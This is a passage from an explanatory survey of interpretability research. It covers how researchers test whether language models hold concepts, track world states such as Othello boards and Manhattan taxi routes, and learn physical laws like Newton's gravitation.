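The preeclampsia experiment tests a longer chain. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant patient with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver results. The model was likely to suggest checking for visual disturbances or protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia.

To trace the computation, the researchers used a *replacement model*, which approximates the original with features that are easier to interpret. The features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, and pregnancy contributed the most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active.

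When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model, the features for the confirming symptoms also became inactive, and the answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. The researchers had already found this rival diagnosis in the model's activations. If suppression had merely damaged the model, it could have produced any answer, or nonsense.

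Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the output, such as the changed answer, as their most important evidence. Their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects on other features are bound to agree with the replacement model. They also chose their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

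This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate state linking the patient's condition to further symptoms. It does not establish the robustness that Yetman requires, since it concerns one prompt. A sceptic could also say that the state only connects one set of medical words to another. Answering this objection would require cases in which the usual word associations and the correct diagnosis predict different symptoms.

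### How interventions mislead

Many interventions push activations to values they never take in normal use. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for errors in code to minus five times its maximum, although the ReLU step in their autoencoder prevents any latent from being negative. The model then predicted the output of a faulty program as if its misspelt variable had been spelt correctly. A network's behaviour under such conditions need not resemble its normal operation.

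One safeguard is to check whether the intervention works only where the feature is normally active. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. If the intervention had simply forced a word into the output, it should have worked at other positions too. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

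Even swapping activations between two ordinary inputs can change the model's answer through a path that the model does not otherwise use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda described this "interpretability illusion" in 2024. Suppose one part of a network computes two numbers. The first is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary input, but a positive value would make the answer "Austin" more likely and a negative value would make "Sacramento" more likely. The network gets its answer through another part.

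| Step | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| Dallas prompt | (1, 0) |
| Oakland prompt | (−1, 0) |
| Dallas prompt after a swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) |
| Dallas prompt after a swap of both numbers | (−1, 0) |

Along the direction (0.71, 0.71), the reading is 0.71 for Dallas and −0.71 for Oakland. Replacing the first reading with the second changes the vector to (0, −1), and the later layers now favour "Sacramento". This direction combines a number that carries the information but has no effect with a number that has an effect but normally carries no information, so the experiment only appears to have found where the network stores the state. Replacing both numbers with Oakland's reveals the mistake, because the second stays at 0 and the answer does not change. Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers have disputed some criticisms of this kind, but comparing a partial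 swap with a complete one is an easy precaution.

Earlier research found that steering vectors often have the intended effect on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some questions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this problem in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the difference between the model's mean activations for answers that showed a behaviour and for answers that did not. Strong steering can also degrade the text the model produces.

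Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the resulting vector. This suggests that steering fails when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a representation, since it may have one with a more complicated shape. Successful steering does not identify a unique direction either, since vectors from seven kinds of prompt pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

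### When the mapping does the work

The most general problem is with the alignment map, φ. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, *every* algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that for any given output each layer has some activation vector that would produce it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

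If every input has its own activation vector, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify the two inputs from their vectors, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supply a vector that makes the later layers produce that output. The network then passes the test even though the map did the computation.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice too. They used text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order in the second sentence as in the first, and uses it to choose the name. They trained alignment maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on untrained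 models, whose weights were random. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

Requiring φ to be linear restores much of the test's evidential value, because a linear map can rotate the activation space but cannot carry out an elaborate computation of its own. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a linear map roughly followed the model's own performance during training, while accuracy with an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. The restriction is justified only to the extent that networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always do so. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so the restriction is not a complete safeguard.

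A researcher can also test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which suggests the map had memorised how to handle particular names. Their random models are another control, like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes. If a map does as well on an untrained network as on the trained one, its success is not evidence about what the trained network learned.

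Inserting only values that real inputs produce rules out the most extreme interventions, but it solves neither of the last two problems. The interchange experiments on Pythia already used only such values. In the Texas example, the inserted reading of −0.71 came from a real prompt, and only its combination with the rest of the vector was abnormal.

The Golden Gate and preeclampsia experiments are less exposed to this problem than they may seem. The researchers trained their feature-finding networks to reproduce the model's computations, not to make particular interventions succeed, so the networks had no opportunity to learn the desired answers. The main risk is selection bias, since the researchers chose which features and prompts to report.

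### From a used state to a concept

A state is a representation by Yetman's standard if it passes these tests at ordinary strengths, with a restricted map and on new cases. Yetman explicitly leaves open whether such representations are concepts. Beckmann and Queloz go further and treat the Golden Gate feature's sensitivity, specificity and effect on the output as a functional counterpart of having the concept.

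Interventions most directly test the role in inference, one of the requirements for a concept set out earlier. The Texas state meets this requirement for one inference, because replacing it changes the capital the model gives. Interventions are less informative about misapplication. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, but Yetman does not, and gives the example of a Toronto map that is wrong about everything except the highways. For a driver who stays on the highways, this map works as well as a perfect one. A state could likewise pass every intervention test on a narrow set of prompts while being wrong about most of what it supposedly represents.

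The next step is to make one change and check many conclusions. If a researcher replaces the model's representation of Texas with that of California, the model should change its answers about the capital, the largest city, the neighbouring states and the nearest ocean. If it answers "Sacramento" but still places the state on the Gulf of Mexico, the researcher has found only a step in the recall of capitals, not a concept of Texas. Experiments on game boards and street maps apply this test to whole domains, where changing the represented position should change which moves are possible.

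## Testing whether the model tracks the state of a world

Games and street maps let researchers check many consequences of one internal state at once, because the rules determine exactly what can follow from each situation. A *state* here is whatever about the present affects what can happen next, such as which discs lie on which squares or which corner a taxi has reached. A model that receives only a list of moves can predict what comes next by working out which state the moves have led to. Working out the state requires less knowledge than knowing the law by which states change, which the next section covers.

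### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained an eight-layer transformer on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All the trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter squares on the far side of the board.

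Each transcript was a list of squares, with a separate token for each square. The network received no information about the rules, the colours or which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The top prediction of the copy trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the copy trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

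Memorising games cannot explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a version of the network trained only on games that did not open with C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent. But the network could have learned local patterns that recur after different openings, so the researchers looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, but a more flexible probe with a hidden layer reduced this to 1.7 per cent. A flexible probe can sometimes learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed. But the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so most of its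 success must come from something the trained network had learned.

The researchers then edited the network's representation of the board. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then let the network finish its computation. Suppose a row contains one of the player's own discs, two opposing discs and an empty square, in that order, so the player can legally move to the empty square. If an edit turns the opposing disc next to the empty square into the player's own, that row no longer makes the move legal. A network that uses its representation of the board should then stop predicting the move, unless another line allows it.

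To score an edit, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the edited board, took the same number of top predictions from the network, and added up the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. These cases are especially hard for the echo view to explain, because the network cannot have stored what usually follows a position that no transcript could have contained.

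### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because researchers had trained them to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Suppose that, for a given square, the network's activation along some direction is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and a white disc gives the opposite. Over a whole game both colours average about 0, so no linear probe can separate black from white along that direction.

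With the new labels, linear probes reached about 99.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. This difference shows how easily researchers can miss a representation if they test only the categories that people would use first. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board by adding a multiple of one direction to the activations. Their average error was 0.10 for changing a disc's owner and 0.02 for erasing a disc, compared with about 2.7 if the predictions had stayed the same. Because these edits are simple additions, they largely avoid the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised about flexible alignment maps.

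Yuan and Søgaard (2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*) found that a linear probe worked even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. Much of the board therefore seems to be computable in very few steps.

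### A board assembled from local rules

A programmer would probably compute the board by starting from the opening position and updating it after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer for each move to do this, up to 60, but Othello-GPT has eight.

Researchers who examined its individual neurons in 2024 found signs of a different method. One neuron became active after a move to A4 if B4 and C4 were occupied, and it pushed the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is often right, but it fails when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the error. It also applies only to those squares, although the same pattern can occur anywhere on the board. The researchers' best guess was that the network combines a great many such rules, though they could not rule out a general procedure alongside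 them.

From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network does not always compute it first. Late in a game most empty squares may be legal, so a simpler rule could be enough to predict the moves. But editing the network's representation of the board changed its predictions in late positions, with an average error of 0.11. The network seems to use both the board state and a shortcut, as with the two routes from Dallas to Austin.

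In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found another sign that networks keep mainly what they need for legal moves. They took networks trained on Othello and trained them further to output the whole board. The predicted boards often had errors, but the legal moves on an incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. They describe the networks as recovering "enough of" the board to work out the next move. Their networks were weaker than the original Othello-GPT, and their top predictions were legal about 90 per cent of the time, so the finding may not fully apply to Othello-GPT.

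The evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the board holds even if the network computes the board state with local rules, because the state is still accurate and the edits show that the network uses it. But the local rules make it doubtful that the network has learned the general rule for trapping and flipping discs, or that its method would work on a larger board.

### Judging a map by its routes

Even near-perfect prediction of legal next moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of its world. Suppose three intersections, A, B and C, lie in a line from south to north. One-way streets lead north from A to B and from B to C, and a bypass leads south from C back to A. A model that always predicts "north" is right at two of the three intersections. On a similar loop with 100 intersections, it would be right at 99, without any information about where it was.

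Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, therefore proposed tests that use longer continuations. Let q(s) be the state that a route s leads to, L(q) the set of continuations that are legal from state q, and Lₘ(s) the set that the model accepts after s. In practice, the model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1 per cent. The model has fully recovered the world if, for every legal route s,

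Lₘ(s) = L(q(s)).

Nobody can check every route, so Vafa and colleagues sample pairs of routes. In the *compression* test, both routes lead to the same state, and the model must accept the same continuations after each. For example, the routes "north" and "north, north, south, north" from A both end at B. The model fails if it accepts "north, south" after the shorter route but not after the longer one.

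The *distinction* test checks whether the model can tell apart routes that lead to different states. The route "north" ends at B and "north, north, south" ends at A. North is the only legal next move from A or B, so a test of single moves cannot separate them. But "north, north" is legal only from A, and "north, south" only from B. A continuation separates two states if it is legal from only one of them. *Recall* is the share of separating continuations that the model also treats as separating. *Precision* is the share of continuations the model treats as separating that actually are. Both the compression and distinction tests are necessary, because the model that always predicts north would pass compression perfectly but have a distinction recall of 0.

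They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained some models on the shortest paths between real pick-up and drop-off points, some on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and some on random walks. They also tested the two original Othello networks.

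| Training data | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Othello network trained on random games came close to passing every test. Researchers had also read and edited the board state in this network's activations, so the evidence from its outputs and activations agrees. The networks trained on sensible play or efficient driving did much worse. One likely reason is that good players and drivers encounter only a small share of the possible situations, so a model can predict their moves well without representing the rest.

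All three taxi models chose a legal next turn more than 99 per cent of the time, but even the best failed half of the compression pairs. Vafa and colleagues had the best model generate 6,400 journeys and drew a map of the streets these implied. Whenever a journey included an illegal turn, their algorithm added a false street, chosen to fit as many of the following turns as possible. The map had streets whose labels did not match their direction and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they added random errors to correct journeys at the same rate as the model's, and the map from these journeys was much closer to the real one.

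The models also performed badly when forced to take detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the moves with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 69 per cent for the model trained on shortest paths. The random-walk model was much less affected, but its share fell to 51 per cent when 75 per cent of the moves were replaced with the legal ones it had rated least likely. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

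Their tests examine only outputs, but others have used the results to draw conclusions about models' internal states. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) cite the taxi results as showing that models trained to predict the next token often fail to encode the street network internally. When they trained models to predict several moves ahead and to match their own later internal states, the routes were legal more often and more robust to disturbances. This shows that the training objective affects the routes a model produces, but it doesn't show that the original model had no internal map.

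### Inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each intersection and used these directions to read off the taxi's location during held-out journeys. In layer 18 of 48, they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

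To find out whether the model used these directions, they carried out a relocation test. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at X, they changed the activation vector h to

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X,

where u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. If the model uses its represented location, it should now choose the move that leads from T to the destination. In a sample of 200 cases it did so 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the directions of random intersections and never without an edit. In a larger set of cases, the test worked at least once for 99.3 per cent of the intersections and in more than half of the cases for 94 per cent. The lower figure is the more informative one, because a single success is a lenient standard.

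A map shows streets as well as intersections, so the researchers also tested whether the model represents where each move leads. In one test, they added the direction for an intersection to the activations, gave the model a legal move and measured which intersection's direction grew most. Out of more than 4,500 candidate intersections, it was the correct next one for 76.6 per cent of the streets they tried. In another test, they trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection from the activations during ordinary journeys. The probes were right for 89.2 per cent of legal moves at intersections left out of their training, including moves that the taxi did not take.

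These results are less conclusive than those about location. A probe might derive part of the answer from the layout of the map, since moving north shifts the taxi in roughly the same way everywhere. The test with added directions uses the model's own computation, but its results depend on how each model responds to the intervention. In a smaller model that Beckmann and colleagues trained with an extra objective, the correct intersection was among the top five for only 17.5 per cent of streets, although the probes recovered 94.8 per cent and the model made fewer illegal moves. The evidence therefore suggests that the model represents a nearly complete set of intersections and a good but less certain set of streets.

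Beckmann and colleagues also found that the model chooses its route using both the map and a *goal compass*, a two-dimensional part of the activations that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. Setting the compass to a chosen direction made the taxi head roughly that way, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the taxi completed only 23 per cent of journeys to destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94 per cent. So the model can follow the streets without reliably reaching its destination, and researchers have to test these abilities separately.

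### Having a map and losing one's place on it

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the bad routes to errors about where the taxi is on the map, rather than to errors in the map itself. The model tracks the taxi's location using its own estimates from earlier in the journey. When the researchers removed these estimates from journeys of about 30 moves, their accuracy in reading the current location fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent.

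The estimates are vulnerable to noise because the model stores its intersections in superposition. It fits most of the variation among more than 4,500 directions into 244 dimensions, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees. At that angle, if the signal for the true intersection has strength 100, the reading along the neighbour's direction is about 67, so the true intersection leads by about 33. At strength 50 the lead falls to about 17, so the same amount of noise is more likely to put the wrong intersection ahead.

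Many of these errors are harmless. The model tends to represent intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions, so a move that is legal at the mistaken location is usually legal at the true one, and the earlier estimates can then correct the error. Vafa, Chang and colleagues found a similar grouping by legal moves in Othello networks and treated it as a sign that a network lacks the full state. The taxi model groups its intersections this way but still distinguishes almost all of them.

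The harmful slips occur mainly in unfamiliar conditions. The journeys behind the reconstructed map had a median distance of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with 9 in training. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up 5.4 per cent of the states in such long journeys but accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal moves. The signal for the true location was much weaker in these states. Overlap between directions does not explain the 29 per cent of illegal moves in which the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the right one and the whole location signal had broken down.

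This account may also explain why random errors produced a better map than the model's own errors did. A model that mistakes one intersection for another will choose a move that is legal at the other one. Unlike random errors, such mistakes may recur and add the same false streets to the map each time.

Beckmann and colleagues also found that the model can fail the compression test while representing the correct intersection. They inspected 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the model represented the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

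A single disagreement in 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail a pair, so even rare errors can fail many pairs. If the model were inconsistent on one move in a thousand, independently each time, a pair with 30 continuations of 50 moves would have a 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent, chance of passing. A low score can therefore mean either that the model merges or splits places wrongly, or that it starts from the right place but occasionally makes errors later.

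The strongest test of this explanation is to give the model its correct location, which Beckmann and colleagues did by adding the true intersection's direction after every move. The share of long journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success with detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Location errors clearly contribute to the failures, but correcting them did not remove all of them. The remaining failures could come from faults in the map, or from noise that an addition at one layer does not remove. Clearing the noise considerably reduced the probability of illegal moves, which favours noise as the explanation but does not rule out faults in the map.

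The other two taxi models still did poorly in the reanalysis. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the model trained on shortest paths and 17.1 per cent in the one trained with traffic. Vafa and colleagues had recovered the current location from these models more than 90 per cent of the time, but they used a trained probe in the last layer and counted moments in journeys instead of intersections. The choice of measure can evidently make a model look much better or worse. But the poor results on streets and detours agree with the original conclusion that these two models have no coherent map.

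### Whether an unreliable map is a world model

The two groups disagree partly because they define a world model differently. By Vafa and colleagues' definition, a model recovers a world only if it accepts exactly the legal continuations after every route. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, look only at internal states. Let w be the state of the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, f₁ the part of the network that computes the activations, and φ a simplified description of the world. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, for which

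g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

They add that the network has *learned* the world model only if no equally simple function could read the same description directly from the input. They do not require the network to represent the effects of actions, which they leave for later research. They also do not count accurate predictions as sufficient, because a stored table of move sequences could predict every position in noughts and crosses.

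The random-walk taxi model meets this internal definition, at least for locations, and fails the behavioural one. The behavioural definition is more useful to someone who relies on the model's directions, because they need to know that it gets lost on long journeys even if it contains an accurate map. The internal definition is better for studying whether training on sequences can produce more than repetition of those sequences, since it matters there that the map exists and guides the model's moves. We would still say that a person had a mental map of a city if they sometimes lost track of which corner they were on, but if they lost track on every journey, the map would explain very little of what they did.

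The combined standard suggested earlier requires both a suitable internal structure and the ability to use it. By that standard, the random-walk taxi model has a world model for journeys like those in its training, but an unreliable one for other journeys. This doesn't show whether it could learn the streets of another city because, as Wu argues, using a map well is not evidence of being able to make one.

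Both Othello-GPT and the taxi model learned a single closed world with fixed rules, so their results do not transfer directly to general language models. Vafa and colleagues also gave several language models puzzles about which of three people sits in which of three seats. The state was the set of arrangements that the clues so far allowed. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But its compression score was only 0.21, because after two sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements, it often judged the same further clue differently. The score is based only on outputs, so in light of the taxi reanalysis, it could mean either that GPT-4 had no stable representation of the seating or that it had one and used it inconsistently.

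## Testing whether the model has the law behind its predictions

A model can track the state of a world and predict what comes next without having the law that produces the outcomes. Kepler's ellipses give the position of Mars on any date, but nobody can use them to work out the path of a thrown stone. Newton's law of gravitation, from which he derived the ellipses, also covers the stone. The law is

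F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that has learned only the usual shape of orbits may predict them as well as one that has learned the law. To tell the two apart, researchers have to set a task other than predicting orbits.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues proposed such a test in 2025. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and a learning system's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others. A physicist who saw a few values of an unknown quantity in a solar system would first try rules based on masses, positions and velocities. If a network has learned the state of a world, its predictions about new quantities should likewise depend on that state.

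The researchers begin by postulating a state φ(x) for each input x, such as the board that a list of Othello moves leads to. They create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it further on the new task, and compare its predictions for other inputs. Let m_D(x) be the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. When the outputs are 0 or 1, the two scores are

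R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R-IB measures how often the network makes the same prediction for two inputs in the same state (whether it *respects* the state). D-IB measures how often it makes different predictions for two inputs in different states (whether it *distinguishes* states). Both scores are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs. As with the compression and distinction tests, neither score is enough alone.

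Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step right, step left or pause. The routes "right" and "right, pause" end at position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, pause" end at position 3. A dataset labels each position 0 or 1, so there are four datasets for these two positions. For each dataset, the network sees the labels of two other routes, one to position 2 that ends with a step right and one to position 3 that ends with a pause. The table gives the predictions of three imaginary networks when position 2 is labeled 0 and position 3 is labeled 1, and their scores over all four datasets.

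| What the network goes by | right | right, pause | right, right | right, right, pause | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Legal next moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The second network cannot separate the two positions because the walker can make all three moves from either one. The first network is perfect, but its D-IB is only 0.5 because the two positions have the same label in half of the datasets. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that a perfect network gets 1.

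They tested five types of network that had learned to predict moves. On the five-position line, every network's top prediction was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer fine-tuned without prior training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network's guesses depend more on the board.

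Part of the reason may be that the networks grouped boards by their legal moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones, and the other four types showed the same pattern.

The low score for distinguishing boards is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers labelled whole boards at random, so two boards that differed by one disc could have opposite labels. A network that represented the board square by square would tend to make similar predictions for similar boards, which would lower its score. The low score for respecting the state is harder to explain away, because move sequences that lead to the same board should still get the same prediction. But when the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared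 with 75.4 per cent for an untrained one. The transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board in its earlier training, which fits the evidence from probing and editing Othello-GPT.

### A transformer trained on orbits

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in each sequence. On solar systems left out of its training, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

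They then applied a version of the probe designed for continuous quantities. They postulated a state made up of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and each of 100 small datasets used a different simple function of that state. After fine-tuning, the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

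In a more specific test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They then looked for a formula behind its predictions with *symbolic regression*, which searches through combinations of mathematical functions for one that fits well. For one sample of predictions, the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. For another, it returned F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The search returned a different formula for each of the five samples, and none was close to Newton's law. As a control, the researchers ran the same search on a simple predictor that had access to the true state, and the search found Newton's law all five times.

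Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Its predictions clearly did not follow Newton's law, but the five formulas are weak evidence that it had five other laws. Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, and when the numbers follow no simple law, the formula can change with the choice of points.

They also ran a small test on three leading language models from mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. They did not tell the models that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law appears in many of the texts used to train such models, so the test mainly measured whether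 they would recognise that it applied. The models are now more than a year old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the transformer's failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the task. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, each covering about 1.4 per cent of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Every token started training with a random vector, so token 3,500 was no more similar to token 3,501 than to token 12. The network had to learn from the data which tokens were neighbours.

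It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover each token's coordinate from its vector and got an R² of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map cannot calculate distances reliably, and so cannot apply a law that depends on distance. The network might have stored a better map in a non-linear form, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In smaller experiments with sine waves, they found that the error in the map followed

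1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of different tokens. By this formula, a designer who doubles V needs about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues first gave the transformer the coordinates as continuous numbers, so it did not need to learn a map. This made small errors accumulate until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away, so they also added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the transformer to correct for errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the best version that used tokens. Their third change limited how many past positions it could use.

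| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The transformer represented the gravitational force when it was given two of the planet's past positions, but when given 100 it seems to have fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, much as Kepler would have done. The version given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Training that rewards only accurate prediction of orbits therefore does not favour Newton's method, and in this case it favours Kepler's.

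### Whether the law was learned or built in

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because a planet would move in a straight line at constant speed if no force acted on it. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Suppose a planet follows a circular orbit at distance 1 from the Sun, which is at the origin, in units where the planet's acceleration is also 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. If its last two positions were (0.98, −0.20) and (1, 0), continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20). Gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the Sun, so it reaches (0.98, 0.20) instead.

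A network that sees only two positions must work out this correction, which is proportional to the force, to predict accurately. Liu and colleagues built in part of what Newton discovered, that two positions are enough, when they chose the window. The network still had to learn from the data how the force changes with distance. It could not have learned how the force depends on the Sun's mass, because that mass was the same in every orbit.

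Liu and colleagues also found the force only with linear probes, which cannot show that the network uses it, and only because they knew what to look for. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state and recovered the pendulum's energy from its activations with an R² of 1.00. But when they replaced the energy reading with another state's, the changes in the prediction barely correlated with the changes in energy (−0.01). When they trained a new output on the same activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy, the correlation was 0.97. A network is more likely to use force than energy, since the next position depends directly on force, but confirming this would take an intervention.

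A further test would be whether the network can predict non-elliptical motion, such as that of a comet moving fast enough to escape the Sun. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has the law would succeed on cases far outside its training.

Liu, the paper's first author, argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that a network can have a valid world model without Newton's laws. People predict the flight of a ball without solving equations, and several world models may do equally well on one narrow task. He suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where fitting a curve fails but Newton's laws still apply. Finding the laws in a network trained this way would be better evidence of learning than finding them in one given a short window, because the data, rather than the designer, would favour the laws.

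Even so, a model with a built-in assumption can have a lot left to learn. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) used grids of black and white cells. A rule determines each cell's next colour from its present colour and how many of its eight neighbours are black. There are 18 possible combinations of colour and neighbour count, each with two possible outcomes, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules. They trained networks on half of the rules and tested them on the other half. In each test, a network saw eight successive grids and had to predict all 512 cells of the next eight.

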